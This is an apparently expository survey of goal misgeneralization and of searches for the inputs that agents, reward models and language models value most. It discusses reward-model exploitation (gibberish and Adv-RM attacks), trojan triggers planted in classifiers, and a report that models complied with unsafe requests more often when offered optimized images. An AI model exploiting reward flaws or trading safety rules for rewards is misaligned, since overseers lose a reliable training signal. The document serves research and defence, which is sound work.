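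The argument assumes that the agent can see the whole level. A CoinRun agent sees only the area around its character, so it may have to guess where the coin is. When it has to guess, no policy can be perfect on every level. The paper proves a weaker guarantee for such cases.

The experiments used these three games:

| Game | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese placed at random | Reach the corner |
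| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys |

In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers deliberately made the proxy easier to learn by giving the agent six copies of the dish's position but one of the cheese's. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

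With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. CoinRun agents had already improved greatly when the coin was placed randomly in 2% of levels, so the share needed evidently differs a lot between games.

The researchers compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversary. Prioritized level replay draws levels from the ordinary generator and replays those with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL also makes edited copies of levels. Both adversaries trained the agent on distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them, except in one setting in Keys and Chests. In Cheese in the Corner, when only 1% of the generator's levels were distinguishing, every version they tried produced agents that looked for the cheese.

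Longer ordinary training was only a partial substitute for an adversary. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually corrected the goal when it continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, even 1,500 million steps didn't achieve what most of the adversaries achieved in 200 million. An adversary roughly doubles the computing time, because the agent has to play extra levels to measure its regret on them.

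### Where the adversary fails

An adversary that only replays levels can't use a distinguishing level until the generator produces one. ACCEL can edit a distinguishing level it has found to make more of them, but the edits in the main experiments never moved the cheese, so they couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Both methods therefore got worse as distinguishing levels became rarer. When ACCEL's edits could put the cheese anywhere, it found distinguishing levels even though the generator produced none, and the agents learned the right goal.

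The other difficulty is calculating regret, which requires knowing the best possible return. In the mazes, an algorithm can find the shortest path to the cheese. For each level of Keys and Chests, the researchers had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. With regret calculated exactly, ACCEL produced agents with the right goal in all three games, even at the smallest nonzero share of distinguishing levels.

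More complicated environments rarely allow this, so the researchers also tested an estimate that works anywhere. It subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return the agent has achieved there. The estimate is too low when the agent has never played the level well. If the agent could open three chests but has only ever opened one, and still opens one, its estimated regret is zero. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely achieved a high return on distinguishing levels by chance, so the adversary tended not to choose the levels it should have chosen. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

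This failure would also affect a search that only examines a finished agent. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal always gets the same poor return, so one could not tell from its returns alone that a better return was possible. Finding this out would require a solver or a second agent that plays the level well.

### Is it enough to prevent the wrong goal?

Minimax regret training can correct a wrong goal without anyone learning what that goal was. The adversary works without a description of the proxy, and nobody has to look at the levels it chooses. As the agent improves on levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, its regret on them falls and other levels replace them, so the final collection may contain little trace of the original proxy. To identify the proxy, researchers would have to save the high-regret levels during training and watch the agent play them.

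Someone who receives a finished agent may not be able to retrain it, but they can run the search on it and examine the levels it finds. A few clear examples are more useful to them than thousands of levels with high regret, and a person still has to work out what the examples have in common. The search can also miss levels with high regret, and finding none is reassuring only about the kinds of level it could build.

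### Two possible rewards for CoinRun

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from the company Aligned AI that uses levels with moved coins without needing to know the reward on them. The researchers first trained an agent on ordinary levels. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly to the right and receiving no reward, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. Their algorithm, ACE, compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one that it was for reaching the right-hand end and the other that it was for getting the coin.

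The researchers could then show a person an image that scored highly under each hypothesis and ask which looked like success. This is a small-scale use of maximal-value inputs, and it avoids the ambiguity of a single image of a coin beside a wall, because two images from hypotheses that disagree draw attention to the difference. The person's answer supplied a single bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen hypothesis, and the researchers tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins:

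| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, sometimes jumping, at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, with the person's choice | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent did only slightly better than the random agent, and Armstrong and colleagues think this small advantage may just reflect its skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

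The paper describes the problem as solved, which seems too strong because the best agent still missed the coin on more than a quarter of the levels. ACE is also proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it arrives at hypotheses that differ in the right way. Someone had already moved the coins in the 50 levels it explored, so the data contained the contrast the method needed. The two images show which rewards would fit the training data, but one still has to watch the original agent to find out which of them it pursues.

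### A policy that one can read

If a policy is simple enough, one can find the wrong goal by reading it and use probe levels only to confirm it. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose actor is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. PPO adjusts the tree directly, with an ordinary neural network as the critic. Earlier methods often trained a neural network and then approximated it with a tree to explain it, but the tree might behave differently from the network. In the control tasks they tested, their trees had about 50 nodes on average after pruning.

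Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, applies the method to DistShift, a small grid world in which the agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava always in the same place. The agent solved this level consistently, but its tree showed that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. It had not learned to go around lava or to look for the goal.

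The agent's original tree suggested that it would fail if the goal or the lava moved. Marton built levels with both in random places, and the agent got stuck. After retraining on randomized levels, the agent solved them, and its new tree included steps for recognizing the goal and walking into it. Neural network policies failed in the same way as the original tree, but nobody could have seen the reason by looking at their weights.

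The wall-following agent is a less clear case of goal misgeneralization than the mouse that runs to the corner, because "follow the wall" is arguably a fixed rule rather than a goal, and an agent that gets stuck isn't pursuing anything very competently. The method also depends on inputs that are meaningful by themselves, such as "there is lava in front of the agent". A tree that split on the brightness of individual pixels in a CoinRun image would be much harder to read. Trees can also perform worse than neural networks. In a spacecraft-landing task, the tree policy scored −57 on average and a neural network scored 241.

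### What the designer has to supply

These methods, like a search through a learned generator, depend on what someone has chosen to vary. The designer needn't know the proxy goal, but has to suspect which features might matter. Brown and Young could find preferences for colours and shapes because they had built mazes that varied both colour and shape. Their scores average over random positions, so they wouldn't reveal a preference for objects in a particular corner.

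Testing every combination soon takes a lot of compute. A set of 24 objects has 276 pairs, while a set of 100 would have 4,950, even before varying object size or maze layout. A regret search scales better because it concentrates on levels where the agent does badly, but it needs the true reward on every level it tries.

The correct reward is easy to specify in a maze, since reaching the cheese earns the same reward wherever the cheese is. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* acknowledges that real reward functions may be wrong in the rare situations that the search targets. If a reward model had learned to reward being near the corner, a mouse that went there would have no regret under that model, and the search would pass over the level as if the mouse had played it perfectly.

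## Inputs that language reward models and language models value most

No solver can calculate the best possible poem or piece of advice, so developers often train language models on the scores of a reward model. If the reward model rates the wrong things highly, the training scores won't show it. Searching for the answers with the highest scores can expose such errors. Researchers have run similar searches on trained language models, looking for the text or image that a model would choose over anything else. Both kinds of search have returned some readable results, such as "love" or a description of a pleasant afternoon, and some nonsense.

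### How to search when the input is text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed list. For a given prompt $x$, the search looks for the answer

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y}R(x,y),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. Gradient ascent on an image makes thousands of tiny changes at once. A token can't change by a tiny amount, because there is nothing halfway between "love" and "hope".

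The simplest alternative is to score every possible answer, but this is only feasible for very short answers. The Llama 3 language models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows 16 billion two-token answers and 2 quadrillion three-token answers. For longer answers, one can start from any text and replace a few tokens at a time, using the gradient to find replacements that might raise the score. One can also train a second language model by reinforcement learning to write high-scoring answers, much as generators were used to produce Atari frames. Because this model starts out writing ordinary language, its answers tend to stay readable.

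One can also avoid tokens. Many language models accept images, which can be changed gradually. Another option is a soft prompt, a list of numbers that replaces the ones the model normally looks up for each token and needn't correspond to any word.

### Every one-token answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten publicly available reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The tokens included foreign words, emoji, blank spaces and fragments of computer code. Nine of the models came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters.

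Even two reward models from the same developer gave their highest scores to different words. The one built on the language model Gemma 2 gave some of its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder", "HOPE" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The other, built on Llama 3.2, scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "LIFE", "imagination" and "opportunity". The first model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the second gave its lowest mostly to code fragments, such as ".assertFalse".

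Both models also gave very low scores to some words for groups of people. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" scored −11.31, almost as low as ".assertFalse" at −11.43, while "freedom" scored 3.36. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appeared unusually often in answers that people had rejected as unsafe. If so, the model learned to penalize the words because they appeared with offensive content in training, an error similar to a critic's confusion of the coin with the end wall. A one-token answer reveals this error because it shows how the model scores the word without an offensive sentence around it.

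To compare the reward models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where volunteers see two things and pick the one they rank higher. They had the models score several thousand items from the site, then compared the models' rankings with each other and with the volunteers' using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average $\tau$ between two reward models was 0.55, which means they agreed on roughly 78% of pairs. The average between a reward model and the volunteers was 0.29, which means they agreed on about 65%.

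"Unconditional love" came first for five of the ten models, but one model put "Sports bra" first and another put the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. The volunteers' favourite was "Universe", which the models ranked around 320th on average. The volunteers weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures of the items, so we should expect some disagreement between them and the models. The disagreement among the models is harder to justify, because developers had trained them all for much the same purpose.

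Some of what reward models value seems to come from the language models they were built on. Similarity in RewardBench rank explained most of the agreement between models, but sharing a base model explained a little of the rest. Most of the models also gave higher scores to more common words. After the researchers accounted for how positive each word was, this effect remained in two of the ten models for "the best thing ever", five for "the greatest" and eight for "the worst". A reward model's favourite word may therefore depend partly on how often people write it.

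### Good answers to "the worst thing ever"

Christian and colleagues also used a prompt that asked for the worst thing ever. Negative words scored highly, and a search over slightly longer answers for the Gemma-based model returned "regret" and "despair" with some formatting marks. This reward model rates how good an answer is, so these results don't imply that it values despair. Likewise, a high score for "love" may mean little more than that "love" is a sensible reply to a question about the greatest thing.

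A word's score on one prompt can't separate the model's approval of a thing from how well the word fits the question, but comparing scores on opposite questions helps. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "sonder" and noncommittal answers such as "depends" and "impossible". If fit were all that mattered, one might instead expect the best answers to one question to be the worst answers to the other. Subtracting one score from the other gives a scale that runs roughly from love to despair, which better reflects what the model treats as good and bad.

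The wording also affected how finely the models distinguished between words. For "the best thing ever", nine of the ten models responded more strongly to differences among positive words than among negative ones. For "the worst thing ever", five showed the reverse. People shift in a similar way when asked which of two holidays to cancel instead of which to take. Christian and colleagues note that the people who supply training data usually pick the better of two answers, not the worse. They think this may leave reward models less able to tell bad answers apart, which would be a problem because reward models are supposed to discourage harmful answers.

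### Longer answers and gibberish

Allowing a few more tokens raised the scores a lot. In the Gemma-based model, the best single tokens for "the greatest thing ever" scored about 4.6, while "LIFE" with a full stop and bold-type asterisks scored 9.4, so formatting mattered about as much as the choice of word.

The researchers then dropped the request for one word and searched for whole sentences by swapping tokens. One result, which scored 9.7, praised authentic love and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Another search began with a passage explaining that there is no objectively best thing and ended with a garbled version of the same opinion, which scored 9.3. As in pixel searches, the result depended on where the search started. These examples show that a reward model can give high scores to ungrammatical text that a language model would rarely write.

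Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for overrated answers more directly with a method called Adv-RM. They trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. They counted an attempt as successful if the first reward model preferred the new answer to an ordinary one and human judges disagreed. The table compares Adv-RM with simply training a language model on the reward model for much longer than usual:

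| Reward model | What it overrated | Success of Adv-RM | Success of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Answers that repeat the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Nonsense in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Answers without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

Each model had its own flaw. Answers that fooled one Nemotron model didn't fool the other, and attacks on the Skywork model transferred only weakly.

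The second reward model serves as a check. Both reward models are supposed to predict human judgements, so if they disagree strongly, at least one is mistaken, whereas two CoinRun agents may disagree simply because they have different goals. In a test where a third reward model stood in for human judgement, greater disagreement on the Adv-RM answers was associated with lower quality (a correlation of −0.70), but on ordinary answers disagreement was almost unrelated to quality (−0.05). The check also can't find a mistake that both models share.

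Adv-RM's answers are at least made of language. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, removed that restriction. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning but scrambled its tokens before the reward model saw them, so what the reward model scored was no longer natural language. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark. They tested it with 100 prompts and eight answers to each:

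| Answers | Mean score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17.48 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish, first version | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish, second version | +43.78 | 100% |

The two versions scrambled the tokens in different ways. The winning answers consisted of repeated fragments and tokens from several languages, which any reader would recognize as meaningless. Random tokens scored very badly, so the search had to find the particular patterns that the reward model overrates. Those patterns worked reliably. In the second version, the lowest-scoring of the eight answers to a prompt still averaged +42.78.

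The preference formula that Christiano and colleagues used gives a sense of the error. With a lead of 26.3 points, it puts the chance of a person preferring GPT-5's answer to the gibberish at less than one in 100 billion. The formula was fitted only to answers that people had compared, and presumably nobody had asked them about text like this.

Like the coloured noise from pixel searches, these answers show where the reward model fails, not what it rewards in ordinary use.

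### Preferences in ordinary answers

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for a reward model's preferences in pairs of ordinary answers rather than searching for extremes. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and the reward model scores one higher. A language model, the explainer, compares them and proposes specific behaviours that might account for the difference. An editor must be able to add each proposed behaviour to an answer or remove it.

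The researchers then test each proposal by editing. Write $y^H$ for the higher-scoring answer, $y^L$ for the lower-scoring one and $m$ for the proposed behaviour. If $m$ really matters, then adding it to the worse answer should raise the score and removing it from the better answer should lower it:

$$R(x,\,y^L+m)>R(x,\,y^L)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R(x,\,y^H-m)<R(x,\,y^H).$$

This is the same comparison that separates the coin from the wall in the toy critic, applied to text. It is less clean here because rewriting an answer to remove one behaviour can easily change something else.

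Proposals that passed both tests became examples of good explanations, and the researchers trained the explainer to prefer them to proposals that failed. The table gives the percentage of proposals that passed both tests on three reward models. The first column is for an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes, and the range in the last column covers three different explainers:

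| Reward model | Fixed attributes | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21% | 36% | 44–48% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 43–45% |

More than half of the proposals still failed at least one test, so even a trained explainer's plausible explanations need checking. The explanations were more useful for predicting which answer the reward model preferred. Predictions based on them were correct 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 75% to 79% for GPT-4o's explanations.

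He and colleagues also identified preferences that seemed unrelated to quality. They added the preferred behaviours to answers that people had rejected, then trained the reward model to keep scoring those answers lower. This made the reward model harder to exploit and largely preserved its general ability to judge answers.

RewardExplainer would not have found the gibberish, because it only compares existing answers, and a behaviour absent from those answers can't explain differences in their scores. The gibberish search, however, reveals almost nothing about how the reward model ranks two sensible answers. Which limitation matters more depends on what a language model will write when it trains on the scores.

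### Why the trained model may pursue something else

Developers usually don't let a language model chase the reward without limit. Bukharin and colleagues give the standard objective, which for one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[R(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from. The second term is a penalty that grows as the two models' answers become less alike. The policy that maximizes this objective is

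$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

so an answer becomes likely only if its score is high enough to make up for how unlikely it was to begin with.

With $\beta=1$, the gibberish's lead of 26.3 points over GPT-5's answers would multiply its odds by about 260 billion. But if it is 2,048 tokens long and each token is only ten times less likely than a typical token in a sensible answer of the same length, the starting model would produce it $10^{2048}$ times less often than the sensible answer. It would become the more likely output only if $\beta$ were below about 0.006. Zhang and colleagues switched the penalty off for their search.

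Even without a penalty, a model learns only from answers it produces during training, so if it never writes anything like the gibberish, it never receives the score. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model for three times as long as was best for performance, only about 8% of its answers fooled the reward model. Many of the rest were good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM succeeded on every prompt in the same test.

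The mismatch can arise even with ordinary inputs. A search of CoinRun's correct reward would find the coin every time, yet the agent learned to run to the right. Similarly, a language model might learn a habit that scored well on its training prompts. That habit may not match the answer the reward model scores highest, or even the quality the reward model measures.

The highest-scoring answers are still useful for improving reward models. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of Adv-RM's answers to a reward model's training data, marked as worse than ordinary answers, and retrained it. After two rounds, Adv-RM could no longer find bad answers that the reward model scored highly. Language models trained with the improved reward model improved for two to three times as many steps before their answers got worse. So the flaws that Adv-RM found must have overlapped with those that ordinary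 training eventually exploits. The reward model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so the benchmark would hardly have revealed the difference.

### What language models choose for themselves

A reward model and the model trained with it may favour different inputs, so researchers can instead ask the trained model what it prefers. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Ren, Li and colleagues did this with 56 language models. They use "functional wellbeing" to mean that a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, and they take no position on whether the models feel anything.

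Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical critique, sets out how they measured it. They put two conversations into a model's context as if it had just taken part in them and asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" From many such choices, they fitted a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ to each experience. In models of this type, the chance of choosing $A$ over $B$ is

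$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The scores work much like the chess ratings that Brown and Young fitted to maze agents, except that each option also has its own amount of uncertainty. Ren and colleagues also estimated a zero point, so that a negative score stands for a bad experience and not just a less preferred one.

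Among realistic conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its highest average score, +2.30, to those where a user shared a positive personal reflection. Coding and debugging scored +0.70. Jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to persuade the model to ignore its safety rules, scored lowest, at −1.63, and conversations with a user in crisis scored −1.34. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the study, relays the researchers' guess that safety training changed how the model scores such experiences as well as how it replies to them.

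The researchers then searched for inputs that a model would choose over anything else, which they call euphorics. The only training signal was the model's choice between two options. For text, they used reinforcement learning to train strings that a model would find as positive as possible in a hypothetical comparison. The string for Qwen 2.5 72B is a readable description of sunlight through leaves, children laughing, fresh bread, soft grass under bare feet and a "warm cup of tea in my other hand", and it ends with words such as "safe", "loved" and "enough". In some contrived comparisons, models chose a string like this over saving a human life. In a newsletter, the Center for AI Safety calls such preferences "alien" and warns against blindly maximizing them.

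For models that accept images, Ren and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of a 256 by 256 image, starting from random noise. On Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the image's score began around −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps and levelled off near +4.5. The finished images still look like noise to a person, but the models described them as kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces, a woman with a laughing baby, or a Buddha in a garden. Models ranked the images above 97% to 100% of 644 text descriptions, including one of a cure for cancer.

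The same method can produce inputs that models rate as extremely bad. Ren and colleagues made some to test their measurements, but advise against scaling up such work while the moral status of AI systems is uncertain.

### What else changed

A search that optimizes for what a model chooses will find something the model chooses, so measures that weren't part of the search are more informative. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports several such measures. When models were shown an optimized image, their self-reported happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 on a 1–7 scale, and their open-ended replies became more positive. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed, so the images didn't simply confuse them. Ren told Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, that an optimized image also made a model less likely to end a conversation.

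Another experiment gave a model four options that looked the same and showed it an image after each choice. One option led to optimized images, two led to better or worse natural images, and one led to images optimized for a low score. Over 100 rounds, three models chose the option with the optimized images 61%, 82% and 78% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. This is closer to ordinary evidence of a goal than a single answer is, because the model had to try the options, remember the results and act on them.

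Models also complied with unsafe requests more often when the researchers offered optimized images as a reward for complying, though in most cases the increase was less than 5 percentage points.

Ren and colleagues conclude that the choices, self-reports and tone of the replies reflect a "shared underlying construct". Across 42 models, self-reports and choices between ordinary conversations had an average correlation of 0.47, and the correlation was higher in more capable models. At that average, one measure accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other. The two questions are also similar, since the models were asked which experience made them happier and how happy an experience made them.

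Ren and colleagues also trained simple linear probes on the internal activity of twelve open-weight models. The probes predicted the models' choices 82.9% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the scores fitted to the choices themselves. Information about the choice is therefore present before the model writes its answer. As with the probes on the Pong agents, this doesn't show that the model uses the information to choose.

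### A preference or an adversarial example?

The optimized images look like adversarial examples and were made with the standard method for producing them. Still, the other measures suggest that the noise does more than push the model towards answering "A" when it should answer "B". The images also make the model's replies more cheerful and bring it back to the same option round after round, which a trick that worked only on the choice wouldn't do.

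A better version of the objection is that the models may be misperceiving the noise, since they report seeing kittens and babies in it. If a model responds to the noise as though it were looking at kittens, it will probably choose the image, report being happy and write in a pleasant tone, just as it might for a real photograph of kittens. A single error in perception would then move all the measures together. The image would be an adversarial example, but it would work by triggering a preference that the model may really have. We could learn about that preference only from the model's description of kittens and babies, because the pixels would show just how to trick the model into seeing them.

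The optimized images scored higher than the best natural image, so an ordinary picture of a kitten doesn't have quite the same effect. The noise may be activating the features for kittens, babies and rainbows at once, and more strongly than any photograph could. It may also be pushing the model towards positive language in general. One could compare the optimized images with photographs that match the model's descriptions of them, and check whether the tone also changes in replies unrelated to the image.

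An image optimized for one model has little or no effect on another. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* contrasts this with image classifiers, where adversarial examples often transfer, and infers that the images exploit something specific to how each model judges its inputs. But images optimized to make one vision-language model break its safety rules also rarely work on others, so poor transfer is normal for adversarial images on these models. Poor transfer is equally consistent with two explanations: the models have different preferences, or they share a preference for kittens but each can be fooled only by its own kind of noise.

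A person can read exactly what the model reads, so the optimized text avoids the problem of perception. It raises a different problem because it describes bare feet and holding a cup of tea, though a language model has no body. The text resembles what a person might write when asked to describe contentment. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that it remains unclear whether such systems express their own feelings or play a character by representing what a helpful assistant would feel. Williams similarly argues that the evidence doesn't distinguish pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, value judgements or role-play.

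Whether a model feels anything may not matter much for finding its goals, but whether it is role-playing matters a great deal. A model can consistently answer that a cosy afternoon is better than a cure for cancer without ever giving up anything for a cosy afternoon in its work. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes testing whether several measures agree and whether the supposed state also predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The experiment with four options partly meets the second test, but its rewards were still the images from the search.

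*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* adds that an intervention shouldn't damage a model's ability to register whether it is succeeding or failing. The optimized images may cause such damage. With one in view, the share of test conversations that models didn't rate as clearly negative rose from 79.3% to 96.3%, although the conversations were the same. If a model rates almost no conversations as clearly negative, its ratings are poor evidence of its preferences. Scores on mathematics and programming tests didn't change, but that doesn't rule out this kind of damage.

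A search is easier to interpret when it optimizes a choice that the model makes in its actual work. *Visual Persuasion*, by Cherep, studies models that choose what to click on, recommend or buy. It starts with ordinary pictures, such as product photos, and edits them systematically to find what makes a model choose one over another. As with probe mazes, the results depend on what someone chose to vary. But if a shopping agent keeps choosing the edited version, a person can compare the two photos and see what changed, and the agent's choice could cost a customer money.

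## Tests in which the right answer is known

Most of the searches so far ended with researchers judging whether a result made sense, but a few included a further check. Rupprecht and colleagues confirmed one prediction by placing their driving agent among distracted pedestrians, and Ren and colleagues checked their optimized images against measures that the search hadn't used. Neither check measures how often people interpret such inputs correctly. Researchers can measure this by planting a known answer in a network and counting how many people find it without being told. They have done this mostly with image classifiers and language models, so it isn't clear that the results hold for value networks.

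### Hits, false alarms and a cheap baseline

Suppose someone inspects 100 agents, of which 10 pursue a wrong goal. The hit rate $h$ is the share of those 10 whose wrong goal the inspector names. The false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of the other 90 that the inspector also accuses of having a wrong goal. If $b$ is the share of agents that really have one, the chance that an accusation is right is

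$$\frac{h\,b}{h\,b+f\,(1-b)},$$

leaving aside wrong goals that the inspector notices but misnames. With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the inspector makes 8 correct accusations and 18 false ones, so only 31% are right. A study that counts only hits can make a poor method look good.

The hit rate also needs a baseline. Random guessing among eight options is right 12.5% of the time, and someone who looks at a few real examples or watches the agent play may do much better. An input search is worth doing only if it beats these easier methods.

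### Synthetic images against photographs

The first careful tests used the standard feature visualization method from 2017. In the main experiment of *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), ten people saw images that strongly activated one unit of a photograph classifier, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with no images. With real photographs that activated the unit strongly, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers were almost four seconds faster on average.

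The synthetic images were informative but worse than the baseline. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Units that looked especially easy to interpret weren't significantly easier either.

This advantage of real images may not carry over to CoinRun, because the test never separated features that occur together. If every frame with an end wall also shows a coin, someone who mistakes a wall detector for a coin detector would still pick the right frame.

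Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy would activate a unit more. This test comes closer to separating features that usually appear together, because someone who thought a unit responded to a dog's whole face when it responded only to the eyes could get the answer wrong. With 50 crowdworkers in each group, those who had seen synthetic images of what activates the unit were right 67% of the time, and those who had seen real images did about equally well. People who had seen no examples were right 60% of the time, and always choosing the copy whose main object remained visible was right 63% of the time.

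So synthetic images, which are supposed to show what causes a response, had no measurable advantage even in a test of exactly that. Fel and colleagues' newer method did help people in a test of this kind, so the older method was part of the problem. All these tests used classifier units and photographs, which people understand well. As far as published work shows, nobody has repeated them with a critic and game frames.

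### Planted triggers in image classifiers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used a harder test, closer to finding a wrong goal. They planted 12 trojans, or associations between a trigger and a wrong answer, in a classifier. For example, the classifier learned to label many photographs containing a fork as a cicada. Four triggers were small patches pasted into an image, four were natural objects such as forks, and four were styles, such as an elephant-skin texture applied to the whole image.

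The researchers then ran nine synthesis methods on the network and showed the results to 1,000 people, with 100 in each of ten groups. One group saw the images from all nine methods. For every trojan, people picked the trigger from eight options. No single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average, and none generally worked for the styles. Combining all the methods gave the best result, though not by a significant margin.

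Maximizing the output for the wrong answer gave no convincing evidence of success when the image was described as a sum of waves, which is the standard approach, but it was among the best methods when a small network generated the image. Maximizing this output also worked better than maximizing inner units associated with the wrong answer. This suggests starting with the value output when searching a critic, but not judging the search by only one way of generating images.

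Attribution did poorly even with images that already contained the trigger. Most of the 16 attribution methods the researchers tried struggled to locate a pasted patch better than a simple edge detector did. This is a reason to be cautious about attribution maps of CoinRun frames, although the test didn't include attribution to inner units, which worked better on CoinRun.

Every question had a correct trigger among its options, so the hit rates don't show how often people would report a trigger in a clean network. Multiple choice also makes the task easier than real debugging, where nobody supplies a list. Casper and colleagues add that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations. That difference matters less for CoinRun, because the end wall accompanied the reward in every training level and could be as strong a cue as any planted trigger. But a reader can tell that a fork doesn't belong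 in an image of a cicada, whereas a wall looks reasonable in an image of "high value".

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later competition that added four triggers the entrants didn't know: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The entrants could use any method and had no list of possible triggers. Two of the five entries found all four. One trained an image generator to draw patches that caused the wrong answer. The other synthesized no images. It tested a long list of words to find concepts that affected the trojaned network more than an ordinary network trained on the same photographs.

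Tagade and Rumbelow's entry found three of the triggers by optimizing pixels directly. They first had to change the objective, because simply maximizing the output tended to show the normal features of the class and hide the trigger. Similarly, if an agent pursues a mixture of goals, the highest-valued state may show only the strongest one.

The comparison with an ordinary network should also be useful for agents. One could take a trained CoinRun agent, train a copy further on levels with randomly placed coins, and look for states that the two agents' critics value differently. Starting from the same agent would avoid differences that come only from the random seed.

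### What a maximum leaves open

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) deliberately built networks whose visualizations were wrong. They added a small circuit that distinguished photographs from synthetic images and handled them differently. The visualization of a unit that responded to feathers in photographs could then show a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell from 69.1% to 68.7%.

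Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues showed in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) that someone can also make visualizations misleading without adding parts to a network. They found that the real images with the highest scores still reveal what the unit detects, so an auditor who doesn't trust a network's developer should look at those images as well as the visualizations. The CoinRun researchers had no reason to deceive anyone, so for their agents these results show only that a network's response to synthetic images can be unrelated to its normal behaviour.

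Something similar happens in unmanipulated networks. Geirhos and colleagues compared the internal activity caused by a synthetic image of a class with that caused by photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the network's layers, the two differed about as much as the activity caused by photographs of different classes. Only the later layers represented the synthetic image as an example of its class.

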